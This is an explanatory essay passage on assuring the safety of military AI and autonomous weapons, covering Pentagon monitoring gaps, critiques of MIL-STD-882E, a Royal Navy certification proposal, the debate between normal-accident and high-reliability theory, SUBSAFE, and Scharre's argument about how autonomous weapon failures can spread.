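Some projects may have no records to submit. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon's responsible AI principles encourage such monitoring, and the division that teaches staff about those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

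### Criticism of MIL-STD-882E and a British proposal

Some critics doubt that existing methods suit autonomous systems even when applied properly. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from a robotics research group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that methods such as MIL-STD-882E "do not rise to this challenge" of assuring teams of people and advanced machines. According to the summary, no method links the conditions that the whole system must always meet with software requirements that engineers can verify.

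In the helicopter example, engineers can write "the weapon never launches after the operator refuses" into software and check it. They can't do the same with "the operator always has enough information to refuse", because that depends on displays, radios, training and fatigue as well as code. But the summary is short and describes work still to come, and the school has not necessarily adopted its view. MIL-STD-882E also covers more than the criticism suggests. It grades software by how much control it has and whether anything can intervene before harm occurs, and requires more rigorous work where nothing can. A near miss that shows an operator had no time to intervene would be a reason to change the grade.

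*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes a narrower criticism, that the military standard gives little guidance on which precautions suit which level of risk. It proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, which also rates how easily a driver could avoid harm after a fault, for example whether at least 99 per cent of drivers could do so. A similar rating for weapons would require engineers to quantify the operator's ability to stop a mistake, and near misses would provide some of the data.

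*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, proposes a larger change for the Royal Navy's autonomous ships and weapons. The Navy currently divides assurance in two. Equipment authorities use safety cases to show that a machine is safe to operate, and training authorities make sure that people operate it safely. Senior officers called duty holders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Spayne and colleagues compare the division to Britain's roads, where a car has to pass an inspection and its driver has to pass a test.

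An autonomous ship doesn't fit the division between certifying equipment and certifying people, because the machine does part of the driver's job. Equipment authorities can't certify a learned model's judgement the way they certify ordinary software, and training authorities know how to teach people but not how to check a model's training data. Spayne and colleagues therefore want a third certificate, stating that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", supported by assurance throughout its life. The other two certificates would remain, since the ship still has an engine and people still have to maintain it.

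Their view that autonomy should be adjustable, like the volume on a radio, would be useful after a near miss. If a ship misjudged a crossing at night, its duty holder could require remote control after dark and still allow autonomous operation by day. They also expect that some systems will never be certified. The assurance model is still hypothetical, and they were testing it through interviews with duty holders, designers and other specialists. The interviews can show whether such people would use the model, but it would take trials or years of service to find out whether it prevents accidents.

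### Whether organisations can learn enough

All these procedures assume that an organisation can learn from its near misses faster than new faults appear. The sociologist Charles Perrow challenged this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some serious accidents are inevitable, however careful the staff, in systems that are both complex and tightly linked. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight links spread the effects before anyone can stop them. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

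Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, radar operators reported a missile launched from Cuba because a test tape simulating such an attack was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan also argued that organisations learn less than they could because they have reasons to hide errors, blame individuals and protect their reputations. In November 1979 test data again looked like a real attack, this time to NORAD's staff, which gives his argument some support.

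In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, which seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, let junior staff halt dangerous work and rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In an often repeated example, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted aircraft already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

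Perrow's supporters object that these researchers chose organisations that already performed well. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had set out to explain unusually good performance and had never promised it would last. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to do. If serious accidents are inevitable, a government should give up some systems or make them simpler and slower, but if good organisations can prevent nearly all of them, it should invest in better organisations.

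Practice probably explains much of the difference. A carrier's crew lands aircraft many times a day and sees at once when something goes wrong, whereas an air defence crew may serve for years without encountering a false label in real operations. The Gettysburg shot down a jet from the carrier it was defending, so the strike group's high reliability at landing aircraft evidently did not make it reliable at identifying them.

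The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is a better model for assurance. The Navy created it in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers only what keeps the sea out and lets a submarine surface if water gets in. Work on any certified part reopens that part's certification until inspectors approve the result. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not fully certified. This is good evidence that an armed service can stay disciplined for decades. But SUBSAFE deals with a hazard that stays the same, which is easier than assuring weapons whose software and opponents keep changing.

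By Hawley's account, Patriot units had rote training and inexperienced crews, and so fell far short of the high-reliability ideal. One reply is that the Army chose these conditions and could change them, as the positive results of his training trial suggest. His evidence also comes mainly from two accidents, operational tests and his long experience, so it cannot show that every unit was poor. But the Army's slow adoption of training reforms supports Sagan's point that an organisation can fail to do what it knows it should.

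### How far a failure could spread

If safeguards will always miss some failures, the damage each failure can do matters as much as how often failures occur. This point is central to Scharre's case for caution about autonomous weapons. He argues that people control these weapons by predicting their behaviour well enough to use them only where they will work, and by correcting them when they go wrong. Full autonomy largely removes the chance to correct a weapon, so safety depends almost entirely on prediction, which gets harder as the weapon becomes more complex.

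Suppose a weapon that waits for approval attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and its operator notices the mistake and stops. An autonomous version fails only once in 10,000 engagements, but attacks ten wrong targets before anyone can intervene. Both average one wrong target per 1,000 engagements, but the autonomous weapon's errors come ten at a time. If 50 weapons with the same software failed together, they could attack 500 wrong targets. Scharre calls the worst version of this "mass fratricide". Removing the operator also removes the vetoes that would have warned the service about the fault, so the service may not discover it until an accident happens.

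A common reply is that people also make the same mistakes as one another. Crews with the same training and the same misleading display are likely to approve the same wrong targets. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved one such target. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes and that semi-autonomous weapons can fail. His argument depends only on each request for approval giving somebody another chance to notice an error. Near misses in which operators took 15 seconds to object, or accepted the label without question, show that this chance, though real, may be small.

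Scharre cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots could reduce civilian casualties, since human soldiers also make errors and commit atrocities. Montgomery's worry about supersonic missiles is more pressing for air defence, because a ship that waits for permission may be hit. Scharre prefers to combine human judgement with machine speed wherever possible, and thinks people may be able to manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons in limited, controlled settings.

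Engineers can also limit the damage from a fault without relying on anyone to notice it. They can require a weapon to have permission to continue after a set number of launches, confine it to a small area, or stagger software updates across units. Near-miss records can help them set the launch limit. If a weapon can launch every four seconds and the slowest recorded operator took 17 seconds to halt an engagement, a fault could cause five launches before the operator stopped it. A limit of two would prevent the other three, but a ship under real attack by a dozen missiles would also have to wait for permission after its second launch.
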